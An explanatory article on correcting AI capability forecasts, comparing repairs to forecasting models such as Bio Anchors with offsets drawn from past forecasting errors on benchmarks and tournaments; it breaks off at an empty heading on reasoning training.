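# Correcting AI capability forecasts: repairing the forecasting model or applying an offset for past error

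## What it means to correct a forecast of AI capabilities

A forecast of AI capabilities estimates what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments use these forecasts to plan, and AI companies use them to decide when new safeguards have to be ready. In most forecasts that can be checked so far, AI systems gained the capability sooner than forecasters expected. Forecasters can correct for this by working out what their forecasting model left out and adding it, or by measuring how far past forecasts missed and shifting the next one by that much, without asking why they missed. The better method depends on what the forecast is about and how it was made.

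### Targets and sources

Some forecasters fix a date and estimate a score. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 predicted that by June 2022 the best model would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. For MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, they put most of their probability on a score between 44% and 57% for the same month.

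Other forecasters choose a capability threshold and estimate when AI will reach it. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability, often one that people judge dangerous, such as carrying out AI research without human help. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about a much broader ability, outperforming humans at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median answer moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the 2023 survey asked about the "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. The two questions sound similar, but their median answers in 2023 were 69 years apart, so it is worth checking what a forecast was about before calling it wrong.

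A forecast of a benchmark score by a given date can be checked once that date passes, as anyone could do in June 2022 by looking up the best result on MATH. The arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) isn't known yet, and Sarma and colleagues count this among the main reasons it's hard to judge AGI forecasters at all. Any correction that relies on past errors has to get them from questions with known answers, and someone then has to argue that those errors carry over to questions that don't have answers yet.

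As for where the numbers come from, there are three common sources: judgement, trends and models of inputs.

Judgement-based forecasts include expert surveys and platforms such as Metaculus, where users post probabilities and are scored on them. The Metaculus community's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, though the platform's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. A person making a judgement can draw on anything they know, but it is hard to find out afterwards which part of that knowledge was wrong.

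Trend extrapolation is more mechanical. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the usual recipe: pick an indicator, estimate how fast it is changing, and solve for the date at which it crosses a threshold. A popular indicator is the task time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, run the AI system on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against task length, and read off where the curve crosses the chosen rate. (A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are. The AI system itself usually finishes them much faster.)

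Here is the recipe with real numbers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes and its doubling time at about seven months, on data from 2019 to 2025. Suppose the threshold is an eight-hour working day, or 480 minutes. Then the waiting time is

t = 7 × log₂(480 / 30) = 7 × 4 = 28 months.

With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives 16 months. The answer depends almost entirely on the growth rate, and the method doesn't explain where that rate comes from.

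Some forecasts model the inputs to AI development. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to match the human brain, then used trends in hardware, spending and algorithms to project when developers could afford that much. The median estimate was around 2050. A model like this states its assumptions explicitly, so other people can dispute them one at a time. It is also sensitive to those assumptions. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades.

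Many input models use effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a developer trains with four times as much computation as before, and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold. Training computation is easier to estimate than the efficiency gain, for which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

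A forecasting model can also leave out a cause of progress because nobody was using it when the model was built. The obvious recent example is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach an AI model to work through long chains of steps before answering. Developers have used it widely since late 2024, with the clearest gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Even in hindsight, its contribution is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers also began to spend more computation on answering questions within the same few months.

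### Error, bias and scatter

Forecast error here means the forecast minus the outcome, though statistics textbooks often subtract the other way round, which flips every sign. If forecasters expect a score of 50 and the outcome is 70, the error is 50 − 70 = −20. The negative error means that they underestimated progress, and subtracting it raises the next forecast. For dates, underestimating progress gives a positive error. If someone expected a threshold to be crossed in 2030 and it was crossed in 2026, the error is plus four years, and subtracting it makes the next forecast date earlier, which again means faster progress.

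One error on its own is not much to go on. Suppose five forecasts of test scores have come due, with these errors:

−30, −10, −25, −15, −20

Their average is −20. That average is the bias: the part of the error that keeps turning up in the same direction. The individual errors also differ from the average by up to 10 points either way, and this is the scatter. Now subtract the bias from each of the five forecasts, which means adding 20 points to every one. The errors become

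−10, +10, −5, +5, 0

and the typical miss falls from 20 points to 6. What remains is scatter, and no fixed adjustment will remove it.

A group of forecasters whose errors were +20, −20, +15, −15 and 0 missed badly, by 14 points on average, but their bias is zero because the errors cancel out. Adding or subtracting a constant would not make their forecasts more accurate. They need better information or a better method, or failing that, wider ranges around their forecasts.

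All of this assumes that the outcome was measured reliably, which is often less certain than it seems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed over time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a similar change to METR's own measure, which went from 170 tasks to 228, with revisions to 53 of the existing ones. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were describing the relevant abilities as increasingly hard to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Part of a measured error may therefore come from the measurement, and a correction that treats all of it as the forecasters' mistake will adjust for errors they didn't make.

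### One miss, two remedies

In an invented example of the 20-point miss, forecasters expect AI systems to score 50 on a new test in a year's time. A year later, the best system scores 70.

One analyst goes through the forecasters' reasoning to find what they left out. They allowed for better algorithms but assumed that developers would train with the same amount of computation as before, and developers quadrupled it. She calculates that each doubling adds about 10 points on this test, so two doublings account for the whole error. She adds a term for computation to the forecasting model. This is an example of model repair, which means changing the inputs, parameters or structure of a forecasting model to remove a known cause of error.

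Her colleague doesn't look for a cause. He sees that the forecast came in 20 points low and adds 20 to the next one. This is an offset: a fixed adjustment to new forecasts, set from the average size of past errors without a theory of their cause. (In practice he would want many errors to average. One keeps the example short.)

A year later there is another test of the same difficulty, and the forecasters' old method again gives 50. The offset turns that into 50 − (−20) = 70. The repaired model gives 50 plus 10 points for each doubling of computation, so its answer depends on how much computation developers use:

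| Growth in training computation over the year | Repaired model | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70 |
| Twofold | 60 | 70 |
| Fourfold, as in the year before | 70 | 70 |
| Eightfold | 80 | 70 |

While computation keeps quadrupling, the two methods give the same number, so a run of successful forecasts would not show which analyst had the better idea. The offset leaves the forecast too high if growth slows and too low if it speeds up, while the analyst with the repaired model can account for either change.

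Repair has less of an advantage than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the analyst also has to forecast the values in the left-hand column. If she expects computation to quadruple and it doesn't grow at all, she too will predict 70 and be just as wrong as her colleague. Her model helps only if she foresees the change or notices it in time to revise her forecast.

An analyst who repairs her model may also have the cause wrong. Suppose developers introduced reasoning training in the same year that they quadrupled computation, and the extra 20 points came from the reasoning training. The next year, computation stays flat and reasoning training still adds 20 points. The repaired model gives 50, the offset gives 70, and the outcome is 70. The analyst who applied the offset didn't need to explain the first miss, because its cause persisted at the same strength. An offset relies on that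 persistence, while repairing the model relies on finding the right cause and predicting how it will change.

### Late and early warnings of dangerous capabilities

An error in forecasting a dangerous capability matters more than a 20-point miss on a mathematics test, which is mostly embarrassing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that apply stricter protections once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons. These protections take time to build, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it goes on sale.

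Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build, and forecasters expect a model to cross the threshold for a dangerous ability in 36 months. A company that trusts the forecast can wait 18 months before starting. If a model crosses the threshold in month 20, the company will have been building the safeguard for two months and will need another 16 to finish it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats this gap between dangerous abilities and finished protections as a risk in itself that also makes every other AI risk worse.

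Forecasts that predict a capability too early also do harm, which is easier to overlook. Work on a distant threat takes people and money away from present ones. Sarma and colleagues list some of the harms of premature rules: compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that can't be counted because nobody starts it. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too soon can entrench measures that don't work. Officials who prepared for a threshold that AI didn't reach when predicted will also be harder to persuade the next time, even if the next forecast is a good one.

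Someone could reasonably decide that a late warning is worse than an early one and plan for the early end of the range. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for security policy, because being caught unprepared is far worse than building evaluation capacity too soon. This is a margin of caution, which depends on how bad it would be to err in each direction, whereas an offset depends on how wrong past forecasts were. A forecaster with no bias might still advise a government to prepare early, and one who has added 20 points for past underestimation hasn't yet added anything for caution. If a forecaster combines the two adjustments into a single number, nobody can later check whether the offset was the right size.

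## The record of underestimates an offset would be drawn from

An offset is an average of past errors, so calculating one for AI forecasts requires forecasts whose target dates have passed. Researchers have scored only a handful of sets of these, made between 2019 and early 2025. The forecasters usually underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but in the same years they expected too much of supercomputers and green technology and overestimated the number of research papers.

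### Two years of test scores

The 12.7% forecast for MATH came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people took part. They predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in the next three years. Here are the first year's results, with errors in percentage points:

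| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasts were close on video and slightly too high on altered images. On average they were 11.6 points too low, but without MATH they were only 3.0 points too low.

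The forecasters nearly overestimated MATH instead of underestimating it. A single model, Google's Minerva, raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Had Google published it a day later, the forecasters would have overestimated MATH by almost 6 points, and the average error over the four benchmarks would have been less than one point, even though progress on MATH would have been just as fast. An offset calculated from a few questions can therefore depend heavily on the day a paper is published.

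The error can also be measured in time. The forecasters predicted a score of 52% for June 2025, and Minerva reached about 50% three years earlier.

Low effort could explain some of this, since the average prize was about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty participants could express. But Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, also underestimated progress on MATH, even though Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for their forecast and they worked without those limits. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, meaning that they saw only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score even four years later.

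The next round of forecasts went better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared forecasts from the summer of 2022, made after the surprise, with the results. By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, so he had been slightly high on MATH and slightly low on MMLU. The Metaculus community did a little better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median MMLU forecast for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should give about 74%.

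Two questions are too few to show that Steinhardt had no bias. Still, people forecasting the same score in the same summer made very different errors, so a bias measured on one group may not apply to another. Adding the first year's MATH error of 38 points to Steinhardt's second forecast, a median of roughly 70%, would have given about 108%, which is above the maximum possible score.

### The 2022 tournament

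The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

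Among the 38 were three about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. A fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The organisers' own account, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

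| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by much more. An event with a probability of 25% is not very surprising, and the domain experts gave the QuALITY outcome nearly even odds. In their first round of forecasts, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva achieved that summer. The domain experts ended with a median of 80%. Steinhardt suggests that they may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

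According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. All the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Olympiad gold was the biggest surprise, and its timing was partly luck. Google and OpenAI both announced in July 2025 that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If two of the problems had been that hard, there would probably have been no gold that year. Even so, 2.3% was a very low probability for an outcome that depended on which problems the organisers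 set.

AI researchers who answered surveys made similar mistakes. In mid-2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach a wide range of milestones. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that ChatGPT and then GPT-4 reached some of these within months, though the researchers had expected them to take years. One was writing an essay for a school history class. In a similar survey Grace ran in 2016, the researchers expected too little progress in language and programming but too much in game-playing and robotics.

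### A threshold in virology

Test scores are easy to collect, but governments and AI companies mostly want a correction for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, for which there is little evidence. The most relevant study is *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Most experts in the study expected AI to reach a particular level of ability in virology only after 2030, but it had already done so by the time the study came out.

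Those experts' forecasts were off by at least five years. A company that trusted them and needed 18 months to build a safeguard would not have started work on it.

It is still one threshold in one field. Because "after 2030" could mean 2031 or 2050, only the error's minimum size is known, and nobody can include it in an average without guessing the exact size.

### Where forecasters expected too much

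Forecasts from Metaculus fit least well with the idea that forecasters constantly underestimate AI progress. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts there about AI progress between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the forecasts on those questions for bias.

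These questions used all sorts of units, from test scores to share prices, so Prieto couldn't simply average the errors. Instead he used the fact that a Metaculus forecast is a probability distribution, which means that every outcome falls at some percentile of it. If the forecasts are unbiased and their ranges are about the right width, the outcomes should be spread evenly between the bottom and the top. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, the outcomes bunch towards the top. (On questions where a lower number meant faster progress, he reversed the scale.)

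Prieto found no evidence of bias when he pooled all 69 questions, because he couldn't statistically distinguish the spread of outcomes from an even one. When he separated the questions by subject, he found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough that it could be chance.

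In mid-2023, an analyst who counted every question in the tournament as AI progress would have calculated an offset of about zero. Counting only the benchmark questions would have given an offset that raised the next forecast.

Prieto gives reasons for preferring the benchmarks. Several of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and some of which don't contain the kind of chip used for AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. These objections are sensible, but they would be more convincing if somebody had written them down before the answers came in, because it is easy to find fault with questions whose answers don't fit the conclusion.

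Older Metaculus forecasts don't settle whether forecasters underestimate AI progress. Prieto also looked at 34 questions from a tournament of late 2019 and early 2020 and again found no bias, though there were too few questions to split by subject. He cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. Nearly all of these questions came due before ChatGPT or shortly after it, so they provide little evidence about the years when AI systems improved most visibly. On this record, an analyst working in 2021 would have had no obvious reason to raise forecasts of AI progress.

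The 2022 tournament contains a similar contrast. Its participants were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about climate technology:

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

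The superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. Evidently the forecasters were not cautious about new technology in general, and an offset to correct for such caution would have made their climate forecasts worse. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to mere optimism about their own field.

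### How many separate mistakes?

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament look damning for the superforecasters, but how damning depends on whether they were four separate surprises. Treat the group as a single forecaster, and suppose first that the outcomes had nothing to do with one another. The chance of all four happening is then

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. A forecaster who runs into a 1-in-32,000 event almost certainly has a bad method.

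But the outcomes were clearly related, since a better language model tends to do better at mathematics, exams and reading all at once. At the other extreme from independence, suppose that whenever AI wins Olympiad gold, it also scores high on the other three tests. Then the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the chance is 1 in 500 if the outcomes are independent and 1 in 12 if they are linked in this way. In both cases the true chance lies between the two extremes, and if the experts' is near 1 in 12, their record could easily be bad luck.

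One possible shared cause is that forecasters underestimated spending on training. Cotra and Piper noted that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra and Piper thought spending would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The tournament's forecast of the largest training cost by 2024 was already wrong in 2023, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Someone who expects small budgets will expect weaker models and therefore lower scores on every test. If so, the four misses largely came from a single mistake about spending.

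The studies also overlap. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament, and at least one person took part in both. Some tournament participants had read Steinhardt's first results, which one of them described as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Later forecasters, including the people in the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, had still more misses to learn from. Their errors can't simply be pooled with those of forecasters who had no warning.

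Even a much longer list would contain errors in different units. The record includes an error of −38 points, one of at least five years, and a medal given a probability of 2.3%. The signs of errors in costs, like those in dates, also need care. The superforecasters' error on the cost of hydrogen is −$3.00, although they expected too much progress. Prieto's percentiles avoid the problem of units. If outcomes on benchmark questions have typically landed around the 80th percentile, an analyst could use the 80th percentile of the next forecast instead of its median. The size of that adjustment would depend on how wide a range the new forecasters give, so overconfident forecasters would get too small a correction.

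A harder problem is that most of the scored forecasts looked one to three years ahead, while the forecasts people most want to correct, such as those for AGI, may look ahead ten years or more. Prieto found that accuracy was about the same for questions less than a year from resolution as for those about two years away, which is mildly encouraging, but two years is still much shorter than ten. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

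The MATH forecast shows how much an offset can depend on the way past error is measured. In the summer of 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected AI to take about four years to reach a score of 50%, but it took about one. An analyst could describe that as an error of three years, or say that progress took a quarter of the expected time. If a new forecast puts AGI 20 years away, subtracting three years leaves 17, while dividing by four leaves five. No long-range AI forecast in these studies has come due yet, so they can't show which correction is closer.

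## The case for repairing the forecasting model

On this view, forecasts miss because the forecaster made a particular mistake, such as assuming too low a growth rate or leaving out something that drives progress. Once the forecaster fixes that mistake in the model, the size of the correction follows from the calculation, so there is no need to choose between subtracting three years and dividing by four. The correction also shrinks if the cause later weakens.

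Repairing the model also has a practical advantage, because a forecast's inputs are easier to check than its outcome. An offset has to be calculated from forecasts that have come due, and recent forecasts that put AGI decades away won't come due for decades. But someone who assumed in 2020 that algorithms would improve at a certain rate could compare that rate with measurements two or three years later.

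The best-documented example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, usually called Bio Anchors. What went wrong with it is easier to understand once you know how this kind of forecast derives a date from spending.

### From money to a date

The forecaster multiplies what a developer spends on chips by the computing power a dollar buys and by how long the developer runs the chips to train a single model. The result is the physical computation used in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Multiplying this by the efficiency of the algorithms gives effective compute.

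The growth rates multiply in the same way. Suppose that each year developers spend twice as much, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, training runs get 1.25 times longer and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

2 × 1.4 × 1.25 × 3 = 10.5

a year. If the forecaster thinks that some capability needs a million times today's effective compute, the waiting time is

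t = log(1,000,000) / log(10.5) = 6 / 1.02 ≈ 5.9 years.

Now suppose investors lose patience and spending stops growing. The forecaster only has to change the spending factor from 2 to 1. Yearly growth then falls to 5.25, and the wait rises to 8.3 years.

Spending can't double for ever, of course, so a serious model needs limits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built some into a model it published in 2023. The model caps spending on a single training run at a share of world output, using the formula

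spending = L × (1 − e^(−S/L)),

where S is what the trend alone would give and L is the limit. With a limit of $100 billion, a trend value of $10 billion becomes $9.5 billion, so the cap hardly matters. A trend value of $100 billion becomes $63 billion, and a trend value of $1 trillion becomes just under $100 billion. The same formula limits the total gain from better algorithms. Growth therefore slows as spending and algorithms approach their limits, and nobody has to step in and adjust the forecast.

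Nobody knows where the limits are, though. Epoch AI's 80% range for the spending cap ran from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers drew each uncertain value at random from its range, ran the calculation many times, and counted how often effective compute passed the required total by a given year. Their target was transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution. The median date was 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The researchers warned readers not to take these numbers as their overall view.

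Epoch AI also kept a dated list of changes to the model. In October 2023, for instance, it revised its figure for investment growth because it decided that the trend across all significant training runs was a better guide than the trend for the very largest. Anyone who disagrees can put the old figure back and see how far the forecast date moves. An offset would be hard to dispute this way because it is a single number, with no parts to change separately.

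### How Bio Anchors arrived at 2050

Cotra first had to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology. A summary of her report by Epoch AI gives the central estimate for each one and the weight she put on it:

| Comparison | Computation needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
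| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these were too low. The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a network needs before it becomes clear whether a change has made it better or worse. A short horizon is anything up to about 17 minutes, a medium one goes up to 12 days, and a long one up to 32 years. (This is a different quantity from METR's task time horizon.)

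Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to jump to about $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years, and later grow more slowly, up to a maximum of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Overall, she estimated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid a false impression of precision.

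By February 2026, that date looked much too late to the blogger Scott Alexander, who reexamined the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thought Cotra had been right about most of what her critics attacked, including the idea that progress would come mainly from more computation, so he looked for the input that had made the forecast wrong.

He relied on a report card that John Crox had published in 2025, which compared the assumptions behind this family of models with Epoch AI's data. According to those data, physical computation for training had been growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which makes about 10.7-fold growth in effective compute. Alexander writes that Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth in effective compute, but this seems to be a slip, because 3.6 is the measured figure for physical computation alone. Cotra's own assumptions give about

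1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

for spending, price and algorithms.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. In 2020 the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the distance still to go at about twelve orders of magnitude, which is a factor of a trillion. If growth is constant, the waiting time is 12 divided by the logarithm of yearly growth:

- at 2.5-fold growth, 12 / 0.398 = 30.2 years, or 2050
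- at 3.6-fold growth, 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, or about 2042
- at 10.7-fold growth, 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years, or about 2032

This leaves out the ceilings, the early jump in spending and the spread between the biological comparisons, but the 2.5-fold figure still gives Cotra's published date, which is a good reason to think it correctly describes what she assumed. Replacing it with the measured rate brings the date forward by about 18 years.

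### Finding the faulty input

Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI put at 200%. She had also left out the trend towards longer training runs, which added a smaller error in the same direction. Alexander describes her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar as pretty close.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image recogniser of 2012. The last needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards a transformative model would be slower than progress on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat, so she lengthened the halving time.

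That adjustment was only part of the problem. A halving time of 16 months means efficiency gains of about 68% a year, which gives a date of 2044 in the simplified calculation. The larger problem was the choice of task. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while researchers working on the most advanced models still had many to find.

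Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and said she had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. An early response, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, noted that most of her time had gone into the biological comparisons.

Many critics looked there too, understandably, since one of the comparisons counts the computation done by every nervous system in history and assumes that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode worm. But an error in the target has little effect on the forecast date. At 2.5-fold growth, a tenfold error moves the date by two and a half years, and moving it by 18 years would take an error of more than seven orders of magnitude. Alexander reports that dropping every comparison except the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the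 forecast.

Another tempting repair would have been to raise the forecast for computation. Anyone watching AI companies build enormous data centres in 2024 or 2025 might have concluded that forecasters had underestimated the money. Here is what the simplified calculation gives for different repairs:

| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 2050 |
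| Physical computation only | 4.8-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithms only | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Correcting physical computation alone still leaves the date six years later than correcting both. The table probably overstates the benefit of this repair, because it leaves out the jump to $1 billion that Cotra had already assumed for 2025. Raising the forecast for computing power would not have helped the Metaculus forecasters, who overestimated its growth while underestimating benchmark scores. But Alexander slightly overstates the case when he says that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. On this calculation it would have been four years out, though that is much better than 18.

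The right repair also depends on whose forecast it is. The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected too little spending, and Hadshar substituted their numbers for Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters expected image-recognition algorithms to become twice as efficient every 1.6 years, which was faster than Cotra assumed and closer to Epoch AI's late-2022 estimate of nine months. But they also expected the price of computation to halve only every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. These inputs move the model's median from 2050 to about 2090.

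So an analyst who updated Bio Anchors in 2022 with the views of very good forecasters would have improved its worst input and still moved its forecast 40 years later. The superforecasters didn't accept the model. They gave transformative AI by 2070 a probability of under 4%, while the model with their inputs gave about 35%. Defenders of model repair can at least point out that the cause of the shift was easy to trace. Hadshar identified spending as the largest source of the difference, because the superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost only $35 million.

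### Davidson's model and the move to 2030

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Bio Anchors through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It added a feedback loop that Cotra had left out, in which AI systems that can do part of AI research speed up the development of better chips and algorithms, which leads to more capable AI systems. Davidson also estimated that going from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. That would take ten years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and just under four if it grew 10.7-fold, before counting any help from the AI systems themselves.

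According to Alexander, this addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. It was a sensible change to the model's structure and moved the forecast in the right direction, but it didn't correct the original mistake. Davidson kept a low figure for algorithmic progress. In early 2026 Alexander thought that AI had barely begun to contribute to its own development, so that contribution couldn't explain why earlier progress had been faster than forecast.

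Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model makes two changes that together move the date for AI that could automate the whole economy from 2040, in the online version of the model, to about 2030. Crox first raised growth in effective compute to roughly 12-fold a year, which brought the date forward to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If so, they were further along than Davidson had assumed, and full automation would need about 5,000 times less effective compute than in the original.

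The faster growth rate comes from measurements, and Crox calls that change uncontroversial. The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox calls it more debatable. A modeller with several uncertain inputs can usually find a defensible combination that gives whatever date seems reasonable at the time. Alexander remarks that 2030 fits the current mood, so that agreement isn't independent support. The case for the repair has to rest on the measured inputs, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and nobody can yet check either date.

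Even the measured input is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three published estimates, equivalent to efficiency gains of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is the tenfold figure given earlier, with a range from 2 to 50. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year and these rates apply from 2020, the simplified calculation gives 2034 for a twofold rate, 2028 for tenfold and 2025 for 50-fold. Since 2025 has already passed, a 50-fold rate can't have held throughout unless the target was also too low.

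A fairly simple way to handle this kind of doubt is to enter a range instead of a single value. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected at the time that Cotra had not done this in Bio Anchors for important quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If she had allowed for efficiency gains of 30% to 200% a year, the simplified calculation would have given dates from 2050 at the lowest rate to 2036 at the highest. Readers would have seen how much the forecast depended on the number she had researched least, and she would probably have put the probability for the years before 2030 above 8%.

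### Reasoning training as a missing cause

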